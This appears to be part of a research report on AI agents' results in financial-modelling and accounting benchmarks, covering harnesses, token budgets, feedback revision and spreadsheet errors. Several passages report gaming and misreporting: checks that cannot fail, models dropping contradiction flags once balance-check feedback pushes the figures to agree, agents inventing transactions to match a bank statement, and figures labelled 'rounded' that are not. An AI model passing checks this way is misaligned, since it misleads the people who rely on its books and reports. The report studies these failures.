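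In the one example given of a missing sense check, an agent let a product's share of customers grow past 100%, and its market estimate was about 50 times too large. The 2% for missing sense checks probably understates how much good checks could help, because each workbook is counted only under its main cause, and a sense check could also have caught some of the misreadings. For example, an agent that pays everyone twice would notice if it compared the payroll per employee with the salaries in the assumptions.

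### Checks that always pass

The house standards require a sheet of checks in each workbook, with one cell on the cover that shows whether they all pass. Agents do add checks, but many of them can't fail. In one task, GPT-6 Astra forecast each item as the average of its past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those five figures, which is true of any average. The check would pass even if the agent had copied all five figures from the wrong row, or if the company had just lost its largest customer.

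A useful check of a financial model, like a reconciliation, needs an independent figure, such as a bank balance, an industry's typical profit margin, or the value investors place on similar companies. Poeltl and colleagues found that even their top-ranked agent compared its results only with other figures in the same workbook.

Sometimes the check itself works but the cell that summarises the checks doesn't. In a task called Momentum, Grok 4.6 used this formula:

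IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL")=0, "OK", "FAIL")

The summary formula on the cover counts the checks that contain the word FAIL and shows OK if there are none. But a check that breaks contains an error such as #VALUE!, which the formula doesn't count, so the summary still shows OK if 23 checks pass and one breaks. Counting the cells that contain OK and requiring all 24 would fix this. Poeltl and colleagues found this kind of fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents. A faulty summary is worse than none, because a manager who sees OK on the cover may not open the sheet of checks.

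On the harder tasks, the agents tended to pack their logic into long, deeply nested formulas, which make it harder to find the source of an error. Even GPT-6 Astra in Codex left key inputs unnamed and filled small models with thousands of unused formula rows or columns. A reviewer has to work out which rows or columns affect the result.

### Why other benchmarks report higher scores

AI agents appear more capable in other tests of financial modelling. As of 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led version 1.0 of Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) with a score of 76.67%. The tasks are typical of investment banking and private equity, and each would take an expert at least five hours. Claude Fable 5.1 took about half an hour on average, at a cost of $15.93.

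Each agent attempts every task in two ways. In one, it fills in a template that already has the right sheets and layout, and a program calculates the share of cells that match an expert's financial model. In the other, it builds the workbook from scratch, and an AI judge calculates the share of requirements met. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.8% with the template and 72.6% without it.

These scores are so much higher than 16% mainly because they give credit for partly correct work. An agent that gets 77 of 100 cells right in a template scores 77%. The pass rate on MBABench-2.0 gives no such credit. The tasks in MBABench-2.0 may not be much harder. With partial credit, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90.1 on MBABench-2.0, higher than its score on the Vals AI benchmark. However, an unchanged workbook would get about 50 of those points.

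The two benchmarks also rank the agents differently. GPT-6 Astra leads MBABench-2.0 but came eleventh on the Vals AI benchmark, with 71.70%. Its presentation score on the Vals AI benchmark was the best of all 77 models, at 87%. That may be one reason it leads MBABench-2.0, where a few formatting mistakes are enough to fail a workbook. The benchmarks also use different harnesses, so the difference in rankings may not come only from the models' own abilities.

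The detailed results help explain the 77% score. When Claude Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas and 81% of those on presentation, but only 64% of those on numbers. According to Vals AI, a formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of them contains a wrong value. Suppose a model calculates profit as 20% of sales. If the agent enters sales of $40 million instead of $50 million, the formula is still correct, but it gives a profit of $8 million instead of $10 million, and the tax, cash flow and valuation that depend on profit are also wrong.

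Scores were lowest on work with long chains of calculation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on discounted cash flow valuations and on leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer pays for a company mostly with borrowed money. It scored 87% on summaries of a company's data, where a mistake affects fewer other figures.

Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, which uses GPT-6 Luna as the judge instead of GPT 5.4 Mini. The template scores don't depend on a judge, but the scores for workbooks built from scratch could change even if the workbooks stayed the same.

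BankerToolBench, a benchmark of 100 investment-banking tasks, uses a separate rubric for each task. Each rubric can therefore include details that matter only in that deal, which general criteria would miss. The disadvantage, according to Poeltl and colleagues, is that testing the judge on every criterion becomes impractical, and BankerToolBench checked its judge only on overall results. MBABench-2.0 avoids this problem by using the same criteria for every task, but many of them concern general good practice rather than the particular deal.

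Vals AI warns that even a high score on its benchmark means substantial but incomplete work that isn't ready for a client. When the leading agent built workbooks from scratch, more than a third of the numbers checked were wrong, and a manager would have to find those errors without an answer key. Most of the formulas were right, so correcting a few early figures might fix many of the later ones, but the manager would first have to trace the errors to their source.

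## What repeated inspection, tools and larger budgets add

A language model can edit a workbook in a single call by reading it once and writing a program that makes every change. An agent can instead read part of the workbook, make a change, look at the result and continue. Suppose a sheet lists twelve monthly costs of $10,000 each, with their total of $120,000 in the row below. A program written in one call might add all thirteen rows, including the total, and report $240,000. An agent that looks at the result can see that it is twice the total on the sheet and correct the range.

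### One script or many steps

In *FINCH*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both ways of working on 172 finance and accounting workflows. Many come from the emails and spreadsheets of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and others come from investment firms, governments and the World Bank. To find realistic work, the team looked for emails that asked a colleague to change an attached spreadsheet, and compared successive versions of the same file to see what staff had changed. The median workflow involves 15,000 cells.

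In the single-call tests, a model received the spreadsheet as text, with the address, value and formula of each cell, and wrote one Python program. If the program crashed, the workflow failed, because the model got no error message and no second attempt. The agent tests used the ChatGPT and Claude products, which could open files, run code and respond to the results. A model judge decided whether each workflow passed.

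| Model | Single call | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.0% | 41.9% (Pro mode) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 50 workflows as an agent and 35 with a single call. This is a better comparison of the two methods than the ChatGPT result, because the ChatGPT agent ran in the more expensive Pro mode.

Dong and colleagues attribute the agents' gains to their ability to inspect spreadsheets repeatedly, revise intermediate results and recover from partial errors. This is plausible, but they didn't test these abilities separately, and the agents could also browse the web. Browsing probably explains little of Claude's gain, since human graders passed none of its attempts at the 11 workflows that involved web search. According to the paper, the agents' way of reading spreadsheets was also poorly suited to complex layouts, while the single-call models received a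 format designed for them. Working in steps could therefore help more than the table suggests.

Working in steps still left many errors. The team attributed 35% of the Claude agent's failures to misunderstanding or miswriting formulas, 25% to using the wrong data, 25% to faulty code, 10% to misunderstanding the task, and 5% to formatting and presentation. An earlier version of the paper, *FINCH* (2025), explains that the team stopped at the first clear error in each workflow, so these figures leave out any later ones.

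Repeated inspection may not help an agent that reads only a spreadsheet's displayed values. In one of the energy-trading spreadsheets, a column's heading suggests a daily measure of exposure to a gas price index, but the formula underneath shows that the column contains a 55-day payment timing. Dong and colleagues found that models tended to rely on values and neglect formulas.

The July 2026 version of the paper still covers only models from late 2025, so its pass rates don't show what current agents can do.

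### Longer workflows

Human graders also checked the work of GPT-5.1 Pro and passed 38.4% of it. The pass rate was 44.3% for workflows of one or two tasks and 23.5% for longer ones.

| Tasks in the workflow | Workflows | Pass rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 48.6% | 13.1 minutes |
| 2 | 84 | 42.4% | 17.4 minutes |
| 3 | 33 | 33.3% | 18.7 minutes |
| 4 or more | 18 | 5.6% | 17.4 minutes |

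Mistakes can build up over a long workflow, because an agent that copies the wrong column in the first task may use it in every later calculation. But length isn't the only reason for the fall in the pass rate. GPT-5.1 Pro passed only one of the 18 longest workflows, which account for about half of the fall. Most of those 18 involve web search, and the agent passed only one of the 11 web-search workflows in the whole benchmark.

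The number of tasks is also a poor guide to how much work an agent must do. When Dong and colleagues ran a newer agent, Claude Cowork with Opus 4.6, on 20 workflows, 18 of them took between 6 and 25 tool calls. The other two required web searches and took 71 and 107. The difficulty of the business logic and the links between sheets affected the number of calls more than the number of tasks did.

### A command line or specialised tools

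Agents also differ in how they act on files. Some get a fixed list of functions, such as one that reads a named sheet. Others get a shell, a command line where they can run programs they have written. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using the same models, tasks and basic instructions. One of its two benchmarks was APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

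| Tools available | Claude Opus 4.8: score | Claude Opus 4.8: tokens per task | GPT-5.5: score | GPT-5.5: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised functions | 41.1% | 397,000 | 39.8% | 328,000 |
| Shell | 48.5% | 215,000 | 44.6% | 176,000 |
| Shell and specialised functions | 47.2% | 396,000 | 45.5% | 257,000 |
| Programs limited to the specialised functions | 40.1% | 337,000 | 37.8% | 256,000 |

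Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored higher with only a shell than with only the specialised functions, and used a little over half as many tokens. The share of tasks solved completely also rose, from 24.2% to 30.0% for Claude and from 23.3% to 28.3% for GPT-5.5. Adding the specialised functions to the shell brought no clear improvement.

A shell saves tokens partly because one program can replace many calls. The law firm in APEX-Accounting has 21 invoices from contract attorneys. An agent with a function that reads one file at a time needs 21 calls to read them, and each call adds an invoice's text to its prompt. With a shell, the agent can write a program that reads all 21 and returns only the totals.

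The shell probably raises scores by letting the agent do things that the designers of the functions hadn't anticipated. Combining calls can't explain the higher scores. In the last row of the table, the agent could also write programs that made many calls at once, but only to the listed functions, and it scored slightly lower than with ordinary function calls.

The gain may differ for accounting, since the scores combine three other professions. On the second benchmark, which simulates a software company, the shell raised scores by more than 20 points. Much of that work involved coding and moving information between applications, and a shell is especially useful for both.

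The same freedom makes a shell risky in a live accounting system, where a program with the wrong account number could post hundreds of bad entries in one step. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell only where a company can isolate it, and they recommend programs limited to approved functions where security or compliance rules require such limits. A company could combine the two by letting an agent use a shell to analyse a copy of the company's records but post entries only through an approved function.

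### Two harnesses for the same accounting tasks

Both harnesses in APEX-Accounting let an agent work in a loop with the same basic tools. The one modelled on Ramp's also checks tool calls before running them and lets the agent start subagents. A subagent is a separate loop that does a smaller job, such as reading a group of invoices, and returns the result to the main agent.

These additions made little difference. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in both harnesses in July 2026, and the mean criteria score was 1.2 points higher on average in the more elaborate one. Grok 4.5 accounted for most of that gain, improving from 40.8% to 48.3%, the only change too large to attribute to chance. The other seven models gained an average of 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5's score fell by 0.8 points and Muse Spark 1.1's by 2.8 points.

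Subagents don't seem to explain Grok's improvement. Claude Fable 5 used them most, starting 4.9 per task on average, and gained nothing. GLM-5.2 also used them often and gained only half a point.

Benchek and colleagues copied how Ramp's harness runs but left out specialised skills and any means of learning from earlier work, so the test doesn't show that Ramp's actual product adds so little. A company's own instructions about which costs its clients repay might help an agent more than a different way of scheduling tool calls.

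*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which tests agents on building, repairing and charting business spreadsheets, ran the model GLM-5 in four harnesses on 50 tasks. The choice of harness affected accuracy on whole tasks more than accuracy on individual required cell changes, which varied by only about four points. Whole-task accuracy was 15.5% with the benchmark's own harness, 14.2% with Claude Code, and 8.7% with both Cline and Kilo Code. The gap between the best and worst harness is equivalent to between three and four tasks, so it could be partly chance.

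More steps didn't mean better work either. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than MiniMax M2.5 on every type of task while taking fewer steps on average. A larger share of Claude's steps ran without an error.

What an agent looks for also matters. In one benchmark task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill in missing parts of a bank's financial model. It wrote formulas from general knowledge, such as the textbook definition of book value per share, which is total equity divided by the number of shares. But the formulas referred to cells that didn't match the workbook's layout, and only 4.1% of the required cells were right. The completed parts of the workbook showed which conventions to follow. The benchmark's designers found that Claude Opus 4.6 failed mainly because it didn't inspect workbooks enough and chose the wrong cells to change.

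### Similar answers, different workbooks

On MBABench-2.0, the benchmark for building financial models from scratch, the same AI model could have very different pass rates in different products. Poeltl and colleagues give two examples from October 2026: GPT-6 Astra in Codex compared with ChatGPT, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code compared with Claude for Excel. Yet answer accuracy was largely stable across the commercial products.

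Both results are possible because a workbook needs more than correct answers to pass. GPT-6 Astra set up warnings that appear when someone enters an invalid date or interest rate in Codex, but switched them off in ChatGPT. Switching them off doesn't change any answer, but it can count as one of the few failures allowed.

Claude Fable 5.1 also built its workbooks differently in different products. One task required the circular discount-rate calculation described earlier. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, it copied the calculation over 30 or more rows, one for each round. In Claude for Excel, it used Excel's built-in feature for repeating a calculation, which made the workbook more compact. But it generally explained fewer of its formulas in Claude for Excel, so a reviewer would have less help following them.

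Other weaknesses appeared in every product the team tested with the same model. For example, GPT-6 Astra's unnamed inputs and inward-looking checks appeared in both ChatGPT and Codex. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled figures as "rounded" when the cells still held the full number and only displayed fewer decimal places. Changing the product is therefore unlikely to fix these weaknesses, although a specific instruction might.

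Each commercial product combines its own tools, settings and hidden instructions, so these comparisons can't show which part causes a difference. The results are most useful to someone choosing between the products as they were in October 2026.

### What a larger budget buys

An agent that runs out of tokens has to answer with whatever it has found. To measure the effect, Benchek and colleagues gave five models budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per accounting task. They converted each budget into tokens at each model's prices, assuming that 90% would be input and 10% output. The harness gave the agent an approximate count of its remaining tokens at every step.

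| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain in mean criteria score from $1 to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | 43.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | 12.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | 9.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | 2.8 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | 4.7 points |

Claude Fable 5's score rose from 11.8% with a $1 budget to 55.2% with $50. At the lowest budget, it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% with $1, partly because its tokens were much cheaper. For Claude Fable 5, $10 bought about as many tokens as $1 did for Muse Spark 1.1. With that $10 budget, Claude Fable 5 scored about 48.5%, almost the same as Muse Spark 1.1 with $1.

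Price doesn't fully explain how much each model lost from the restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly as few tokens for $1 as Claude Fable 5 but lost far less, so it must need fewer tokens to produce a reasonable answer.

For most models, larger budgets soon stopped raising scores. Claude Fable 5 gained 30.4 points when the budget rose to $5, another 6.3 at $10 and another 6.7 at $50. Muse Spark 1.1 gained almost nothing after $5. With the $50 budget, Claude Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per attempt and Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25, but their scores were less than four points apart.

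Removing the token limit didn't help either. Benchek and colleagues ran three models with no limit and with the benchmark's usual cap of 5 million tokens, and all three did slightly better with the cap. They suggest that a visible limit pushes an agent to settle on an answer, while an agent without one keeps exploring after it has found its best answer.

### Why the most expensive tasks score lower

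Larger budgets raised scores, but within a single budget, agents often scored lower on tasks where they used more tokens. With a $10 budget, for example, Claude Fable 5's score was about six points lower for every extra dollar it spent on a task. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, probably occurs because agents use more tokens on hard tasks and still score lower on them than on easy ones.

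The following made-up figures show how this can happen.

| Task | Spent with a $5 budget | Score | Spent with a $10 budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $2 | 70% | $3 | 75% |
| Hard | $5 | 20% | $9 | 35% |
| Average | $3.50 | 45% | $6 | 55% |

Both tasks score higher with the larger budget, but within each budget the hard task costs more and scores lower. A manager who looked only at the $10 runs might wrongly conclude that spending causes mistakes and cut the budget, which would make both answers worse. If an agent spends far more than usual on a reconciliation, the task is probably difficult and the answer deserves a closer check.

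Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before acting. Poeltl and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at three levels of this setting. Its average partial-credit score on MBABench-2.0 was 86.9 at low, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum. The differences are small, and they don't report whether more workbooks passed or more answers were correct at the higher settings.

The team also found that the least accurate agents increased their working time the least as tasks became harder. More accurate agents may be better at recognising difficult work and spending longer on it. But this is a correlation among only six agents, and it doesn't show that making a weak agent work longer would improve its accuracy.

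### Which failures a harness can remove

Working in steps appeared to help a great deal in Finch, while a more elaborate harness barely changed the scores in APEX-Accounting. In Finch, a model limited to a single call couldn't see an error message, repair its program or check a result. The agents in APEX-Accounting could do all of this in either harness, so the more elaborate one had fewer problems left to solve.

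A harness can help when an agent can't open a file, repeats a failed action, runs out of tokens or loses track of earlier results. The right tools can also give the agent access to evidence it would otherwise miss. In the investment-research tests described earlier, finance tools more than doubled GPT-5.5's score.

These problems cause a minority of the best models' failures on accounting tasks. Of the 74 low-scoring runs that Benchek and colleagues examined, 18 failed mainly because the agent missed information or didn't follow instructions. A harness that prevented all 18 failures would still have left the other 56.

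Preventing all 18 would also be difficult. The agent that missed the law firm's $23,500 error was working in a loop and had the tools to open the addendum, but never opened it. A harness could list the relevant files that an agent has found but not read, though the features Benchek and colleagues describe don't include such a list. Even with a list, the agent would still have to understand what the addendum meant for the accounts.

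Extra steps can introduce errors. In one run, Muse Spark 1.1 divided a cost correctly and then rescaled the shares. Suppose a company charges 40% of its $10,000 rent ($4,000) to sales and 35% ($3,500) to production, and keeps the remaining 25% at head office. An agent that decides the two departments' shares should add up to 100% would change the charges to $5,333 and $4,667. The new figures add up to the full rent, so they may look like an improvement.

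A larger budget might not have helped with the nonprofit's $15,000 donation either, because Claude Fable 5 had already found the report it mistook for the donor's permission. A harness could have blocked the entry until the agent supplied a letter from the donor, but only if someone had written that rule in advance.

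## Revising the books after an automatic check

FinBalance, the benchmark from Tumpati and colleagues, tests how language models revise their balance sheet after a program flags that it doesn't match their own journal entries. The models corrected many balance sheets, but some models also became much worse at reporting contradictions between the documents.

### From source documents to a balance sheet

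Each of FinBalance's 710 records covers a month, quarter or year at an invented company. The model gets a list of permitted accounts, the opening balances and a set of documents as clean text. Records at the easiest of the five levels have about 8 to 12 documents each, and those at the hardest have 25 to 35, some of them irrelevant. The model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the closing balance sheet.

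One record, for a manufacturer, includes a supplier's invoice for £37,480.16. At the exchange rate on the invoice date, $1.3234 to the pound, the company owes $49,601.24. By the time it pays, the rate is $1.3720 and the payment costs $51,422.78. The extra $1,821.54 is a currency loss, so the model must record it separately from the cost of the purchase. The invoice requires three entries, and the whole record requires 23.

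In 480 of the records, the documents lead to one correct balance sheet. In the other 230, they contradict each other in one of 23 ways, with ten records for each. For example, a company charges a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate has expired and the California rate is 8.25%. The model should flag the contradiction, choose its code from a fixed list, and leave the entries and balance sheet blank.

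Without feedback, the six models that Tumpati and colleagues tested chose the right code in 72% of their attempts. They caught 98% of the bank statements whose closing balance didn't follow from the listed transactions, but only 23% of the cases in which a company reclaimed tax that its suppliers' documents didn't support.

A certified accountant reviewed 143 of the records, including at least one of every kind. The accountant rejected none and suggested minor fixes to seven. The official answers still contain oddities. The answer for the £37,480.16 invoice records the consulting and support lines as raw materials, although a company would normally treat them as an expense.

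### Reported and replayed balance sheets

Tumpati and colleagues score each answer in two ways. The first score compares the balance sheet that the model reports with the correct one, to the cent. For the second, a program applies the model's entries to the opening balances and compares the resulting balance sheet with the correct one.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Difference |
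|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 points |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | +4.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | +31.3 points |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | +40.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | +26.3 points |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | +29.0 points |

Four of the six models scored 26 to 41 points higher on replay. They often wrote entries with the right accounts and amounts but added them up wrong. These errors aren't surprising, because the models had to do the sums in their written answers instead of running code. Five of the six also had step-by-step reasoning switched off, and GPT-5 had it set to low.

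The replayed score is more useful to a company because accounting software produces the balance sheet from the entries. Even on that score, the best model was right only 54.8% of the time. No model scored above 8% on the records with foreign currency.

A model's books can be incomplete even when the difference between its two scores is small. Grok-4.3 wrote only 40% as many entries as the correct answers contain. Its reported balance sheets usually agreed with its entries, partly because both left out the same transactions.

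### What one revision fixes

In the feedback test, the program sends the model a message listing any section where the reported and replayed balance sheets differ, and the model can revise its answer once. In the earlier example, the message gives the reported current assets of $48,500, the replayed figure of $51,300 and the $2,800 gap, but not the entry that caused it.

Suppose the $2,800 is a sale that the model recorded as an entry but left out of its total. Raising the reported figure to $51,300 fixes the mistake. But if the model recorded the same sale twice and the reported $48,500 was right, the program returns the same message, and raising the figure makes the balance sheet wrong. The model can tell which mistake it made only by checking the invoices.

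The team ran this test on the 143 records that the accountant reviewed. Of these, 120 have a correct balance sheet and 23 contain contradictions. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B each reported the correct balance sheet 30 to 33 percentage points more often after one revision.

Most of this gain probably came from better addition. Gemini's increase of 32.5 points equals 39 of the 120 records. On 45 records, its original entries were right and only the reported balance sheet was wrong. One revision corrected 38 of those 45, which accounts for nearly all of the 39. The test therefore gives little evidence that the feedback helped Gemini find missing or incorrect entries. Accounting software would have prevented most of the errors that the revision fixed.

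### Extra drafts and self-checks

A company could also have the model write several drafts and keep the best one, instead of asking for a revision. Tumpati and colleagues tried this on the same 45 records, using the ledger program to choose among three drafts. The chosen draft gave a correct balance sheet for 13 records (28.9%), compared with 38 records after a single revision.

Revising probably worked better than writing a new draft because the model was told which section was wrong and by how much. With a new draft, it had to redo all the additions and could make a new mistake. But the comparison covers only records on which Gemini's entries were already right, so it doesn't show which method is better when an invoice is missing from the books.

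Telling Gemini to check its own work barely helped. Prompts that asked for a final check or gave it a procedure to follow changed the accuracy of its reported balance sheets by at most 2.5 points. A calculator and a search tool didn't help much either, because Gemini rarely used them. The ledger program worked better because it ran every time, whether or not Gemini had flagged a possible mistake.

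### How pressure to balance can hide a problem

The feedback also made the models worse at identifying contradictory documents. Compared with runs without feedback, the share of contradictions they identified fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. There were only 23 contradictory records, so these drops amount to 3, 4 and 12 records. Claude Haiku's drop is large enough to rule out chance, but Gemini's is not.

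A second round of feedback gave Gemini a few more correct balance sheets but cost it more contradictions.

| Change compared with no feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct balance sheets, out of 120 | +39 | +43 |
| Contradictions identified, out of 23 | −3 | −5 |

The expired tax certificate shows how this can happen. Suppose the sale was for $10,000, so the company should have charged $825 in tax. The model applies the 8.25% rate and includes an $825 tax debt in its balance sheet, but its entries follow the invoice, which shows no tax. The program reports that liabilities differ by $825. The easiest way to remove the difference is to delete the tax debt, which also removes the only sign that the company should have charged tax.

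Tumpati and colleagues give a similar explanation. If a model's first answer doesn't flag a contradiction, the program returns differences in the balance sheet, which encourages the model to make the figures agree instead of questioning the documents. This explains why feedback doesn't help a model that missed the contradiction, but it doesn't fully explain why the models did worse than with no feedback. To do worse, they must have dropped some flags that they would otherwise have raised. A model may have flagged the contradiction but also filled in a balance sheet, then removed the flag once the figures agreed.

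In Penrose's year-long test, the agents that invented transactions to match a bank statement were under similar pressure. In both cases, the agent could pass the check without fixing the problem the check was meant to reveal.

### Asking about contradictions separately

A possible solution is to ask whether the documents agree before asking for any figures. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested this on short US tax cases. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from her husband, so she owed $6,621. The researchers then added a sentence stating that the couple filed jointly. GPT-5 mini could decline to answer, but it still returned $6,621.

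Six models attempted 108 cases with contradictions like this one. The four that were most accurate on ordinary cases declined to answer no more than 15% of the contradictory ones. They gave the original case's answer in 63% to 76% of them, without flagging a problem. But when the researchers asked the same models only whether the facts were complete and consistent, they identified 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

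Sadowski and Chudziak then combined the two steps, so that the system gave no answer whenever the separate check found a contradiction. All six models now declined to answer 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases. Accuracy on ordinary cases fell by up to 5.1 points, because the check sometimes reported a contradiction where there was none.

False alarms matter most when contradictions are rare. Suppose a company processes 1,000 bundles of documents and 50 contain a contradiction. A check that catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly stops 5% of sound bundles would stop 40 bundles correctly and about 48 by mistake. The check may still be worthwhile if a person can clear a false alarm in a few minutes.

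The method might work less well on FinBalance, where finding a contradiction can require calculations across several documents. In the tax cases, each contradiction is a single sentence that directly denies another. The tax results suggest that the model should look for contradictions first and see the balance check only if it finds none. The check for contradictions should also continue during the revision, so that the model can't clear a flag just by making the totals match.

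### Balanced books with the wrong documents

Replaying the entries can't show whether they cite the right documents. On the 143-record set, 52% of Gemini's entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Gemini got 57% of entries right when the scoring ignored citations, but its strict accuracy, which also requires correct citations, was only 5%.

Suppose a company receives two $500 repair bills from different suppliers, and the model records both expenses but links each to the first bill. The expenses correctly total $1,000, and the ledger balances. If the company later disputes the second bill, the link in its ledger will lead to the wrong supplier's bill. An auditor who follows the links will find one bill supporting two expenses, which looks like the same expense recorded twice.

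Firmer instructions about citations lowered Gemini's error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, to roughly a quarter of otherwise correct entries. The main difficulty was therefore choosing among similar documents. A company could make this choice easier by matching invoices, payments and contracts by reference number before the model starts, provided the matches are correct.

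The 52% probably overstates how often the citations would mislead a reviewer, because citations are marked correct only if they list exactly the same documents as the official answer. For the payment of $51,422.78, the official answer cites the payment advice and the invoice. A model that also cited the bank statement showing the payment would be marked wrong, even though an accountant might consider that better evidence. Two finance professionals reviewed the official citations on 25 records. Both found all of them at least mostly acceptable, but they gave the same rating on only 72%.

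### What newer models might do with the same feedback

All six models in FinBalance are older or smaller than the leading models of December 2026. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are smaller models from late 2025. The scores don't show how well a current agent would do, especially one that can run code.

Newer models can follow exact feedback much more reliably, at least on simpler tasks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, had 19 models write short texts to fixed requirements, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text still failed, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%.

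Better first drafts explain only part of the differences between models. When Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of small models the same drafts to revise, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'. The models that failed would often return to a draft they had already tried. A harness could stop when it detects a repeated draft, which would avoid the cost of more revisions.

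On FinBalance, a model that nearly always satisfies a check would probably make the reported and replayed figures agree in almost every record. To learn whether it would also keep reporting contradictions, researchers would have to test current models on FinBalance with and without feedback.

### Notes carried from month to month

FinBalance covers one period at a time. Over a series of monthly closes, an agent also needs to remember earlier decisions and unresolved problems. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation where such memory matters. An agent acts as the finance chief of a lending company for 132 months and must keep it from running out of cash. Each month it can close the books, request new funding or do nothing. Funding takes one to six months to arrive, so the agent must request it well before the company needs it.

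Only 16% of the runs by 11 models lasted the full 132 months, while two experienced finance professionals both did. The professionals closed the books in about 94% of months. GPT-5.4 almost never closed them, and it often relied on old figures. In one run, it described the company's cash as a healthy $6.3 million, which was the previous month's balance. The company actually had about $550,000 left and ran out a month later.

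The simulation clears the agent's conversation history every month but lets it keep notes. Han and colleagues didn't compare agents with and without notes, so their results don't show whether the notes helped.

*Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small scale in the same simulation. Gemini 3.5 Flash was given a recommended sequence of steps, which another model call revised after each round of runs. An early version included a step for saving a note each month, and the next version added a step for reading the notes at the start of the month. Survival rose from 45% to 80% on the 20 runs used to choose between versions, but only from 70% to 80%, a difference of two runs, on 20 separate test runs. Lu and colleagues caution against treating such changes as statistically significant.

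They also tested a different kind of memory, which gives the agent summaries of its experience in earlier runs. Over 50 runs per model, the survival rate rose from 44% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6% to 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 26% to 16% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In one run with a summary of past events, Grok decided to raise $18 million but entered $18. It also kept submitting requests while an earlier one was pending, although it had mentioned the pending request in its own reasoning.

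## Finding and recovering from errors in spreadsheets

When an agent writes a program to edit a workbook, some of its mistakes stop the program. Python, the programming language these agents mostly use, prints an error message, and the agent can correct the faulty line and try again. Other mistakes end up in the finished workbook. Excel marks some of these with an error code, such as #REF! when a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists. The rest are silent errors, which produce no error message or code.

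Suppose a company has sales of $400,000 and a cost of sales of $200,000, which already includes $30,000 of delivery charges. The table compares three versions of its workbook: a correct one, one that lists the delivery charges again under overheads, and one in which someone has deleted the cost-of-sales row.

| | Correct | Delivery counted twice | Row deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
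| Cost of sales | $200,000 | $200,000 | |
| Delivery | | $30,000 | |
| Other overheads | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Profit | $80,000 | $50,000 | #REF! |
| Value at ten times profit | $800,000 | $500,000 | #REF! |

The double count is more dangerous than the deleted row, which someone would notice before sending the workbook to a client. With the double count, every formula still works, but the workbook undervalues the company by $300,000.

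### Repairing workbooks in SpreadsheetBench 2

*SpreadsheetBench 2* tests whether agents can find and repair both visible and silent errors. Of its 321 tasks, 100 involve debugging, 100 completing financial models, 97 filling in simpler templates, and 24 charts. The workbooks average 11.8 sheets, and one has 99. Completing a task changes 593.5 cells on average, but a few edits may be enough, because the count includes cells that recalculate when the agent repairs a formula.

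Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours preparing the tasks. Two reviewers then tried to solve each one without seeing the answer. The team revised 96 tasks and dropped about 80 of the roughly 400 candidates, so the official answers have been checked more than most. The designers don't report a human score.

The sample debugging request asks the agent to "audit and fix this file thoroughly". The request lists many kinds of problems the file might have, but not which ones it contains or where they are.

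The benchmark reports the share of target cells that end up with the right value, and the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook is right. The second score also covers cells that the agent should have left alone. These were the results for five of the eight models in March 2026:

| Model | Financial modelling: cells | Financial modelling: tasks | Debugging: cells | Debugging: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
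| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.69% | 34% | 50.38% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.07% | 33% | 39.07% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.26% | 31% | 41.86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.78% | 7% | 28.71% | 10% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62.05% | 8% | 16.76% | 4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34 of the 100 financial models. It got an average of 89.69% of target cells right across all 100, so the other 66 must have averaged about 84%. Someone reviewing one of those workbooks would have to find the wrong figures among mostly correct ones.

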